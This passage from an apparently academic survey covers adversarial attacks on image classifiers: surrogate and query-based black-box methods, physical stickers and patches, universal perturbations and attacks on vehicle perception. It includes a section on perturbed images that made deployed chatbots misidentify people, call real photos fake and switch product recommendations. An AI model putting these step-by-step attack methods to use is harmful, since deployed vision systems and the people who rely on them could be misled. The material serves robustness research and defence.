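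The improvements in $\ell_\infty$ were mostly tiny. On a typical CIFAR-10 model, the score rose from 99.62% to 99.75%. The largest gain in $\ell_2$, on an ImageNet model, was from 93.7% to 98.4%. The scoring also somewhat favours the new method. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results. They also judged both methods against a best curve that came from their own collection of attacks.

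## Attacking a classifier whose weights are hidden

FGSM, PGD and the other gradient attacks need the classifier's weights, which the owner of a commercial service rarely gives out. An attacker without them can either compute adversarial examples on a surrogate model and send them to the target, or query the target many times and use its outputs to guide the search. The first method often works because separately trained networks rely on many of the same features.

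### Training a copy of the target

Biggio and colleagues had already trained a surrogate on 100 files that the target labelled for them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, added a way to grow such a small collection into a useful training set, and tried it on a real online service. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, which trained a classifier on them and kept the architecture and weights to itself. The classifier was 94.97% accurate and returned only a label for each query. The attack went as follows:

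1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind. One starting set had 150 MNIST test images, and another had 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Choose an architecture for the surrogate. For images, a convolutional network is a natural choice.
3. Query the target for the label of every image in the set.
4. Train the surrogate on those labels.
5. Make one new image from each old one, add it to the set and go back to step 3.
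6. After six rounds of additions, run FGSM on the surrogate and send the results to the target.

In step 5, the new image is $x + \lambda\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x F_y(x))$, where $F_y$ is the surrogate's output for the label $y$ that the target gave to $x$, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The attacker therefore queries the target on images shifted in directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so the 100 trackpad digits grew to 6,400 labelled images.

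The surrogates were poor at reading digits, with accuracies of 81.2% for the one that started from MNIST images and 67.0% for the one that started from digits drawn on a trackpad. At a budget of 0.3, MetaMind's classifier still mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples from the first and 78.72% of those from the second. Accuracy was also a poor guide to transfer on traffic signs, where adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from two with 71%. Simple logistic regression surrogates were enough to make models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabel 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples, respectively.

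These rates were measured under conditions that favor the attacker, since a change of 0.3 is plainly visible on MNIST. Thousands of queries may also cost money or attract attention. To reduce the number of queries, Papernot and colleagues doubled the set for the first few rounds, then made new images from only a fixed number of randomly chosen ones per round. If 100 images double three times and the attacker then adds 400 in each of three more rounds, the total is 2,000 queries instead of the 6,400 needed for six doublings.

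### What makes an adversarial example transfer

An attacker who cannot query the target at all must rely on publicly available models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested many of them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures and a budget of 16/255. In most tests the surrogate was ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The targets included four vision transformers, whose design is quite different from ResNet-50's because they divide a picture into patches and compare the patches with one another.

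| Attack | Success on ResNet-50, a surrogate | Average success on the four transformers |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 16.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 22.8% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 40.5% |
| Momentum and four surrogates | 99.4% | 54.4% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on the transformers. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the extra steps exploit details of the surrogate that other networks don't share. The remedies are all meant to keep the attack from depending on those details.

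Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}$$

The attacker steps along the signs of $g_{t+1}$, and $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep. A pixel's gradients build up in the total if they keep the same sign and largely cancel if the sign switches at every step.

Input diversity means changing the picture before computing each gradient. The version in the table randomly resizes the picture and pads it back to a fixed size, so a perturbation has to work at several scales and positions. Other versions shift the picture, mix in a little of another picture, or shuffle and rotate blocks of it.

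An attacker using an ensemble averages the probabilities, logits or losses of several surrogates and attacks the average. A perturbation that fools four networks together is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. The strongest attack in the benchmark, OPS, used only ResNet-50 as its surrogate but combined gradients from many randomly altered copies of the image. It succeeded on about 95% of images against the same four transformers.

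Many published improvements disappeared when the attacks were tested under equal conditions. VMI-FGSM, which steadies the gradient by sampling points near the image, had an average success rate of 52.7% over 13 models, while two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons, in which researchers left out strong earlier attacks or compared a new way of transforming inputs only with methods that adjust gradients. They also note that newer versions of the standard ResNet weights are harder to fool, so results depend on which version a researcher downloads, and that some researchers never save their adversarial examples as image files, which would round the pixel values. Many recent attacks also compute far more gradients than the attacks they are compared with, and the benchmark's tables don't show this difference.

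The benchmark's averages include the surrogates, so they can overstate how well an attack transfers to other models. The plain four-network ensemble averages 66.8% overall but 52.2% on the nine models it did not attack directly. The benchmark also counts every wrong label as a success, including mistakes the target would have made anyway. Against one network trained on adversarial examples, the basic iterative method scored 39.7% and the best gradient-based attack scored 49.7%, but most of those successes were probably ordinary errors.

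Targeted attacks transfer much less well. Wang and colleagues call Everywhere Attack, which averaged 41.3%, the best targeted attack that transforms the input, although their table gives 56.6% for L2T, a method from the untargeted tests. Against the adversarially trained network, OPS reached 45.2% and no other targeted attack exceeded 0.3%.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can measure the gradient instead of borrowing one from a surrogate. This is the approach of Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*. The attacker raises one input value by a small amount $h$, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two answers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

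$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{p^{+}-p^{-}}{2h}$$

where $p^{+}$ is the probability that the target returns after the increase in the input value $x_i$, and $p^{-}$ is the probability after the decrease. Suppose $h$ is 0.001 and the probability of "airplane" is 0.9012 after the increase and 0.9008 after the decrease. The estimate is 0.0004/0.002, or 0.2. If the service rounded its probabilities to two decimals, both answers would be 0.90 and the estimate would be zero.

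Estimating the gradient one input value at a time takes two queries per value. A CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries and ten PGD steps take 61,440. Inception v3 has 268,203 input values, so one gradient takes 536,406 queries.

Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient for only a small batch of values at a time. They change those values immediately and move on to another batch, choosing important pixels more often. For large images, they also search for a perturbation with fewer values than the image. They report that Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeds about as often with these estimates as in its white-box version.

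### Searching without a gradient

Square Attack, published in 2020, uses no gradients. It picks a random square in the picture and, in each colour channel, moves the pixels there to the upper or lower limit of the perturbation budget. It then queries the classifier once, regardless of the size of the image, and keeps the change only if the true label's score has fallen relative to the scores of other labels. The squares shrink as the search goes on, so later changes are finer.

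Evolutionary search works with a population of candidates. Its best-known use is the one-pixel attack, which dates from 2017 and is the subject of Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*. The attacker may change only one pixel, to any colour, which is an $\ell_0$ budget of 1 when counting pixels rather than colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours. That gives about 17 billion candidates, too many to try one by one.

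The usual algorithm is differential evolution. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the pixel's row and column and its red, green and blue values. To propose a new candidate, the algorithm takes three existing ones, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes $a + 0.5(b-c)$. For example:

| | Row | Column | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 12 | 200 | 30 | 40 |
| $b$ | 20 | 8 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
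| $c$ | 16 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| New candidate | 12 | 11 | 220 | 50 | 60 |

A new candidate replaces an old one only if it lowers the true label's probability further. As the candidates cluster around promising pixels, the differences between them shrink, so new candidates fall closer to existing ones.

One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but 0.002% of a 224-by-224 image. Morshed and colleagues note that small images and shallow networks are more vulnerable, and they criticize the 32 studies they reviewed for relying too heavily on toy benchmarks. The one-pixel attack is therefore better evidence about small pictures than about photographs.

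All of these searches need probabilities, because a small change to an ordinary picture rarely alters the label. Boundary attacks such as HopSkipJump need only labels, because they start from an image the target already gets wrong, which can be random noise. The attacker repeatedly halves the line between that image and the original to find the point where the label changes. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. Small random changes at that point do alter the label, and the attacker averages the ones that keep it wrong to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker then steps further into the wrong region, searches back towards the original for a closer crossing, and repeats.

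### A surrogate attack with a guarantee

None of these methods guarantees that the attack will succeed. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) combines a surrogate with queries and proves that, under certain conditions, the attack must succeed within a fixed number of rounds.

For each picture, the attacker queries the target on that picture and 299 similar ones and trains a small surrogate on the answers. The attacker then runs a momentum attack on the surrogate and sends the resulting image, $z_1$, to the target. If the target gives $z_1$ the same wrong label as the surrogate does, the attack ends. If not, $z_1$ joins the training set with the target's label, the attacker retrains the surrogate, and the next search stays close to $z_1$. Each step may be at most 0.99 times as long as the previous one, so the candidates get closer together.

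The proof requires three conditions. On every training image, the surrogate must score the target's label at least $2\eta$ higher than any other label. Its outputs must change by no more than $L$ per unit of $\ell_\infty$ distance. In every round, the attack must find an adversarial example for the surrogate within the shrinking search area.

After enough rounds, two successive candidates are less than $\eta/L$ apart, which is too close for the surrogate to give them different labels. The newer one fools the surrogate, so the surrogate must give the older one the same wrong label. But the older one is in the training set, where the surrogate reproduces the target's labels, so it must have fooled the target too. If $r$ is the initial search radius and $q$ the shrinking factor, this happens by the first round $N$ for which

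$$N \ge \frac{\ln(rL/\eta)}{\ln(1/q)}$$

With Chistyakova and Pautov's values of 0.125 for $r$ and 0.99 for $q$, and invented values of 10 for $L$ and 0.1 for $\eta$, the guarantee takes effect at round 252.

The guarantee depends mostly on the third condition. Suppose the target labels everything within the budget correctly, so there is no adversarial example to find. The surrogate learns the correct label for each candidate, and eventually nothing in the search area fools it. The third condition then fails, and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem therefore cannot show that an arbitrary classifier is vulnerable. Chistyakova and Pautov name this condition as the one they want to relax.

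The experiments tested Contract and Conquer on 100 pictures per dataset against undefended classifiers, with at most 500 queries per picture on ImageNet. On a vision transformer that returned probabilities, it succeeded on every picture, while Square Attack succeeded on 26%. On a ResNet-50 that returned only labels, Contract and Conquer and HopSkipJump both succeeded on every picture, but the largest pixel change averaged 0.153 for Contract and Conquer and 0.361 for HopSkipJump. These distances seem to be on a scale twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, since Square Attack's limit of 32/255 appears as 0.25. The comparison somewhat favours Contract and Conquer because it also uses a pool of 10,000 other pictures, which Square Attack and HopSkipJump don't use.

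### Defended classifiers

Most of these success rates come from targets with no defence. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The tests used 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the budget in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives success rates against a ResNet-50 and a much larger transformer, Swin-L, both trained on adversarial examples.

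| Attack | Access to the target | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | None | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| LGV | None | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES | Queries, with ten surrogates | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| SignFlip | Queries, labels only | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square Attack | Queries, probabilities | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | Weights | 43.8% | 26.0% |

LGV, which attacks several slightly different versions of one surrogate, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 90% of pictures at the same budget. BASES, which adjusts the weight of each surrogate according to the target's outputs, fooled it on 81%. Training the ResNet-50 on adversarial examples reduced both success rates to almost zero. But AutoAttack still fooled the defended model on 43.8% of the pictures, so a developer who tested it only with black-box attacks would greatly overestimate its robustness.

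The attackers' surrogates in these tests had no defence either. When Djilani and colleagues used defended surrogates, the success rate of BASES against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, ahead of Square Attack. Against an undefended target, the same switch lowered success rates by an average of 35 percentage points. An attacker therefore does best with a surrogate trained in much the same way as the target, and published models with strong defences make such a surrogate easier to obtain. A defence that blends a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second on the leaderboard, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training, perhaps because its ordinary half resembles the usual surrogates.

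### Images that deployed systems misread

Commercial systems that accept pictures, such as chatbots, are much larger than these classifiers and answer in sentences. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues attacked six then-current systems: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6 Plus. The researchers had no access to the weights of the systems' image encoders and deliberately used only existing methods.

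Their surrogates were several public CLIP models. CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a caption that fits it end up close together. The attacker chooses a target picture $x_{\text{target}}$ and solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_k \cos\big(E_k(x+\delta),\, E_k(x_{\text{target}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

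where $E_k$ is the $k$-th CLIP model and the cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues used 15,000 steps of PGD, random changes to the picture at each step, and usually a budget of 8/255.

In their clearest test, they took photographs of ten celebrities and made nine altered versions of each, one resembling each of the other celebrities, for a total of 90 images. They then asked four of the systems who was in each picture, leaving out GPT and Claude because those decline to identify people.

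| System | Named the chosen wrong person | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The middle column is the stronger evidence, since a system can fail to recognise a face for many reasons but is unlikely to give the attacker's chosen name by accident. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of famous historical events to match the words "fake news" and asked the systems whether the events were real. The systems called them fake in 37.5% to 100% of the answers. This result is harder to interpret, because some systems may have correctly detected that the picture had been tampered with. When shown an original beside its altered version and asked which was manipulated, the systems identified the altered one by its visible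 noise.

The attack also changed product recommendations. All six systems chose a $440 watch over a $50 one, but after the researchers altered the picture of the cheaper watch to match a Rolex, all six recommended the cheaper watch.

In the celebrity test, targeted success depended heavily on the budget, rising from close to zero at 4/255 to a much higher rate at 16/255. Even at 8/255 the changes are sometimes noticeable, especially in high-resolution pictures. Printed words in a picture also help systems resist the attack. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every system they tested. They had to raise the budget to 32/255 to make systems misread boxes of medicine. But an attacker can try many combinations of pictures on a private account and post only one that works.

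## Physical objects, patches and perturbations that work on many images

The attacks described so far change the numbers in an image file. A car's camera or a face-recognition lock makes its own image file, so an attacker who cannot break into the device can only change what is in front of the lens.

### What printing and photographing do to a perturbation

A printed perturbation has to pass through ink, room light, a lens and a sensor before it reaches the classifier. Printers cannot reproduce every colour. Cameras blur neighbouring pixels together, add noise and record the picture at a slightly different size and angle. If a perturbation raises one pixel by three brightness levels and lowers its neighbour by three, a lens that blends the two pixels cancels the changes.

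Kurakin and colleagues measured how often this happens. They printed adversarial examples on an office printer, photographed the pages roughly head-on with a phone, and used codes in the corners of each page to straighten and crop the pictures. They then counted how many of the examples that fooled Inception v3 before printing were classified correctly afterward. The table's columns give the budget in brightness levels out of 255. The last attack targets the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability.

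| Attack | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Printing mainly ruins adversarial examples made with small budgets and those with the finer patterns that iterative attacks produce. Most of FGSM's coarse patterns survived printing at a budget of 16 levels. Kurakin and colleagues also tried printing only examples that had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence. For the basic iterative method at 16 levels, this raised the failure rate from 40.4% to 60.0%. They suggest that such high confidence often depends on exact combinations of pixel values, which a photograph doesn't preserve.

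*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations in a later repetition with a newer phone. Whether a perturbation survives therefore probably depends on the printer, the camera and the classifier. The attacks worked again, often reducing accuracy to zero, when the researchers computed the loss from the classifier's output on the photographed version instead of the original file.

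### Averaging over many views

An attacker rarely knows the exact angle, distance or lighting in advance. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by optimising over many possible views at once, a method they called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Let $\tau$ be one way of viewing the image, such as a rotation of 10 degrees in dim light. The classifier then receives $\tau(x+\delta)$ instead of $x+\delta$. The attacker chooses a distribution of views and looks for the perturbation with the lowest average loss for the target label $l$:

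$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[J(\theta, \tau(x+\delta), l)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[d(\tau(x+\delta), \tau(x))\big] \le \epsilon$$

The function $d$ measures how different the altered and original versions look from the same view. Athalye and colleagues measured this difference in a colour space where distances roughly match the differences people see. They added the distance to the loss as a penalty instead of enforcing a strict limit.

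Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, but the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[J(\theta, \tau(x+\delta), l)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\nabla_{\delta} J(\theta, \tau(x+\delta), l)\big]$$

At each step, the attacker therefore draws a few random views, computes a gradient for each and moves along the average gradient. Computing each gradient requires differentiating through the transformation that produced the view. Rotating, shifting and brightening a picture can all be written as $\tau(x) = Ax+b$, so the attacker multiplies the classifier's gradient with respect to the view by the transpose of $A$. This passes the gradient at each pixel of the view back to the original pixels that produced that pixel.

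Suppose one perturbation gives the target label probabilities of 99%, 1% and 1% from three views, and another gives it 60%, 55% and 50%. Their average losses are 3.07 and 0.60, so EOT selects the second, although an attack on the first view alone would select the first perturbation. The wider the range of views, the larger the perturbation usually has to be, and it may fail outside that range. The same averaging also defeats defences that alter the input at random.

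Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen target label. They ran Inception v3 on 1,000 random views of each altered picture, with changes that included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling and added noise. On average, the model gave the target label for 96.4% of a picture's views and the correct label for 0.9%.

### The turtle and the stop sign

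The best-known physical demonstrations date from 2017 and fooled image classifiers of that time. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues optimised the surface colours. At each step they rendered the object in 40 poses, at least eight of them new, and the rendering software recorded which surface point appeared at each pixel. They also varied the lighting and colours to allow for errors in 3D printing.

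Researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, then photographed each 100 times from different positions. Inception v3 had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. It called the altered turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It called the altered baseball an espresso in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. The test covered only two objects, and the attackers had the classifier's weights, but it showed that a change of viewpoint is not enough to protect a classifier.

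Road signs are harder in one respect, because the attacker has to alter a real object without replacing its whole surface. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, computed black and white stickers for a stop sign by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|M\delta\| + N(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[J(\theta,\ x_i+\tau_i(M\delta),\ l)\big]$$

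Here $x_i$ is a picture of the sign, and $\tau_i$ distorts the stickers to match how the sign appears in that picture. The pictures included real photographs from different distances and angles, since simulated views can miss physical effects. The mask $M$ confines the change to chosen areas, and $N$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To place the mask, the researchers first attacked the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. They then put stickers shaped like graffiti where the changes were concentrated.

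The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 fixed positions, up to 40 feet away. The researchers then filmed the sign while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

The experiment attacked a small network that the researchers had built themselves, although people often cite it as evidence that stickers can fool self-driving cars. The network recognised 17 kinds of American road sign with 91% accuracy, and the researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand before the network classified it. Some errors were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, the network gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 37% and "Stop" 31%. When the researchers cropped the pictures partly at random, the average rate of the intended error fell to 70%.

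Before a car can read a sign, it has to find it using an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object and labels it. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that another group had tried and failed to fool detectors with altered road signs. But Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a later attack, ShapeShifter, that used EOT to make Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, report stop signs as other objects.

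### One perturbation for most images

EOT finds one perturbation that works on many views of the same thing. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, had already looked for a single pattern that works on many different images. They built it as follows:

1. Start with a blank pattern, $\delta = 0$.
2. Add $\delta$ to the next image in a training collection. If the classifier's label changes, leave $\delta$ alone and move on.
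3. If the label does not change, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters it, and add that change to $\delta$.
4. Clip $\delta$ to the budget.
5. Go through the collection repeatedly until $\delta$ changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

Suppose a pattern covers two pixels and can change each by at most 10. If the first image needs a change of (8, 2), the pattern becomes (8, 2). If the second image then needs a further (5, −4), the sum is (13, −2), which clipping reduces to (10, −2). The new pattern may no longer work on the first image, so the algorithm needs several passes over the images.

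The resulting patterns, built from 10,000 training images and allowed to alter each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels, changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on 50,000 new ImageNet pictures, depending on which of six networks the researchers attacked. For GoogLeNet, a pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, still changed more than 30% of the labels. These rates include label changes on pictures the network had already misclassified, so they somewhat overstate the loss of accuracy.

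The patterns also transferred to other networks. The one computed for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels on the other five networks, and the one for GoogLeNet changed between 39.2% and 46.2%. An attacker could therefore compute a pattern in advance on a surrogate network and add it to any picture. An attacker network can also learn to produce such patterns, or to produce designs for eyeglass frames that fool face recognition.

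### The adversarial patch

A universal perturbation covers the whole picture, which is impractical for someone who can only place an object in the scene. Athalye and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that universal perturbations did not reliably survive changes of view. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, combined the two ideas by averaging over images as well as views:

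$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,s}\big[J(\theta,\ A(p,x,\tau,s),\ l)\big]$$

The function $A$ rotates and resizes the patch $p$ according to $\tau$ and pastes it over part of image $x$ at position $s$. Only the patch's area is limited. Its pixels can take any colour, so the usual perturbation budget does not apply.

Brown and colleagues optimised a single patch to make five ImageNet classifiers output "toaster". VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. Patches optimised on four of the classifiers and tested on the fifth worked much better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster. The patch also worked on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

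The researchers argue that an ImageNet classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick out the most prominent one, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than the banana. They expected an object detector to report a toaster and still find everything else. That was probably right for their patch, but other researchers have since optimised patches against detectors directly. Gupta and Passerone's survey includes patches that hid pedestrians from an infrared version of the YOLOv3 detector, and one on a car's bonnet that stopped YOLOv3 from detecting the car.

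### Cars and depth cameras in 2026

Gupta and Passerone compare eight kinds of attack on the vision systems of connected and autonomous vehicles, including theft of the model and tampering with its training data. They consider the sensors' inputs the most exposed, because printed signs, stickers and lamps are cheap and the attacker needs no access to the model. Recent examples of attacks on these inputs include posters that blend into the road surface and make camera-based detectors report objects that aren't there, and patches that affect sign recognition only when headlights shine on them at night.

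This ranking is based on what published attacks required, not on a count of attacks against cars in traffic. The survey mentions crashes involving a Tesla and an Uber test vehicle as examples of unreliable perception, not sabotage. The consequences of fooling one camera also differ between vehicles. Tesla relies on cameras without lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), whereas Waymo's current system combines 13 cameras with four lidar units and six radars. More sensors make an attack harder, but researchers have also fooled systems that combine cameras with lidar.

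Some failures of machine vision don't involve a wrong label. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida press release from September, describes one in stereo depth estimation. A stereo system has two cameras side by side. It matches each small piece of the left-hand picture to a piece of the right-hand one, then converts the sideways shift between the two pieces into a distance. Nearer objects shift more.

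Stripes interfere with this search because a piece of a striped surface matches in several places. Suppose a pair of cameras calculates distance as 120 metres divided by the shift in pixels. An object 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match equally well, which would put the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

The Florida researchers and their Japanese collaborators projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker. The release doesn't give error sizes or success rates. Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the pattern. According to *DepthVanish* (2025), a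 patch with a simple repeated pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres.

### Do small perturbations describe a real attacker?

Physical attacks weaken the usual reason for studying tiny perturbations. If a bright sticker works, an attacker may have no reason to hide the change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, turned this into a general objection to papers that present resistance to small perturbations as security. Goodfellow was one of the authors. They distinguish five sets of rules according to what the attacker may submit:

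| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | The usual assumption behind small budgets |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Any input that seems ordinary | An advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input that does a certain job | Malware that must still run |
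| Any input at all | A spoken command when nobody is there to hear it |

The attacker in the first row is unusual, because they must start from an input that someone else chose and avoid changing it visibly. The pirate in the second row also starts from a given video, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues report that real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright filters. They argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should name at least one convincing situation in which those rules apply.

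Apruzzese and colleagues raised a second objection in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2022). They could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to make adversarial examples, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders normally have neither the model's weights nor a way to query it.

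The recorded cases of misuse fit both objections. Like the pirates, the makers of the phishing pages in NIST's taxonomy relied on simple edits to images. These cases show that people deliberately evade deployed classifiers with methods that require no knowledge of machine learning. They are weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because people can rarely tell from an altered image how it was made, and a successful evasion may go unnoticed.

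An attacker without gradients can still search for adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one. This is the same search as a gradient attack, but less efficient. Square Attack does something similar with images. A gradient attack is therefore a useful test of what a patient attacker might find without gradients.

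The best reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that resisting small perturbations is a minimum requirement. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one, so a classifier's true robust accuracy against all such changes cannot be higher than against tiny ones alone. A classifier that fails when no pixel value has changed by more than 8/255 has not learned to recognise objects the way people do.

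This reply justifies the research but not the security claims that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. A classifier that passes the test can still fail when someone crops the picture or adds a sticker. In a product where attackers can reach the classifier only through a camera that destroys fine perturbations, it can be reasonably safe despite failing the test. The test is most relevant to security where attackers can upload exact image files, as they can to many online services.

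## Why such small changes work

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had only a rough guess at why a change too small to see can alter a network's answer. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered through the space of possible images, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Nearly every image would then have a pocket close by, but random sampling would almost never land in one. They did not explain why training would produce such pockets. Other researchers have since proposed more specific causes.

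### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets and argued that linearity explains them. Small changes, they said, add up in a neural network much as they do in a linear classifier, because engineers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. When they moved an MNIST digit steadily along its FGSM direction, it stayed misclassified over a long stretch, as their explanation predicts, instead of passing in and out of pockets. They also tested an RBF network, a strongly nonlinear model that is confident only about inputs close to a learned template. At a budget of 0.25, it mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

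Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the classifier's score also grows with the number of inputs, so a larger image isn't necessarily easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel. They also built a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which would make a person unsure of the class too.

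Their own explanation is that the boundary between two classes can run very close to the data without causing any ordinary mistakes. Suppose the classes differ in one quantity, $a$, which is always −1 or +1, while another quantity, $b$, stays between −0.01 and 0.01. The rules "$a + 50b$ is positive" and "$a$ is positive" both classify every example correctly. But an attacker can defeat the first rule by changing $b$ by about 0.02, and has to change $a$ by more than 1 to defeat the second. Training for accuracy on ordinary images therefore doesn't favor the safer rule.

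Linearity therefore explains why one gradient step does much more damage than random noise of the same size, but not why a classifier comes to depend on directions that people ignore.

### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers depend on those directions because they help to get the right answer. A feature, in their terms, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. With two labels, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

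$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

and robust if it stays useful after an attacker has done their worst:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust. If some faint texture goes with photographs of cats, a network will use it as readily as it uses ears. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real images as follows:

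1. Train an ordinary network on labelled images.
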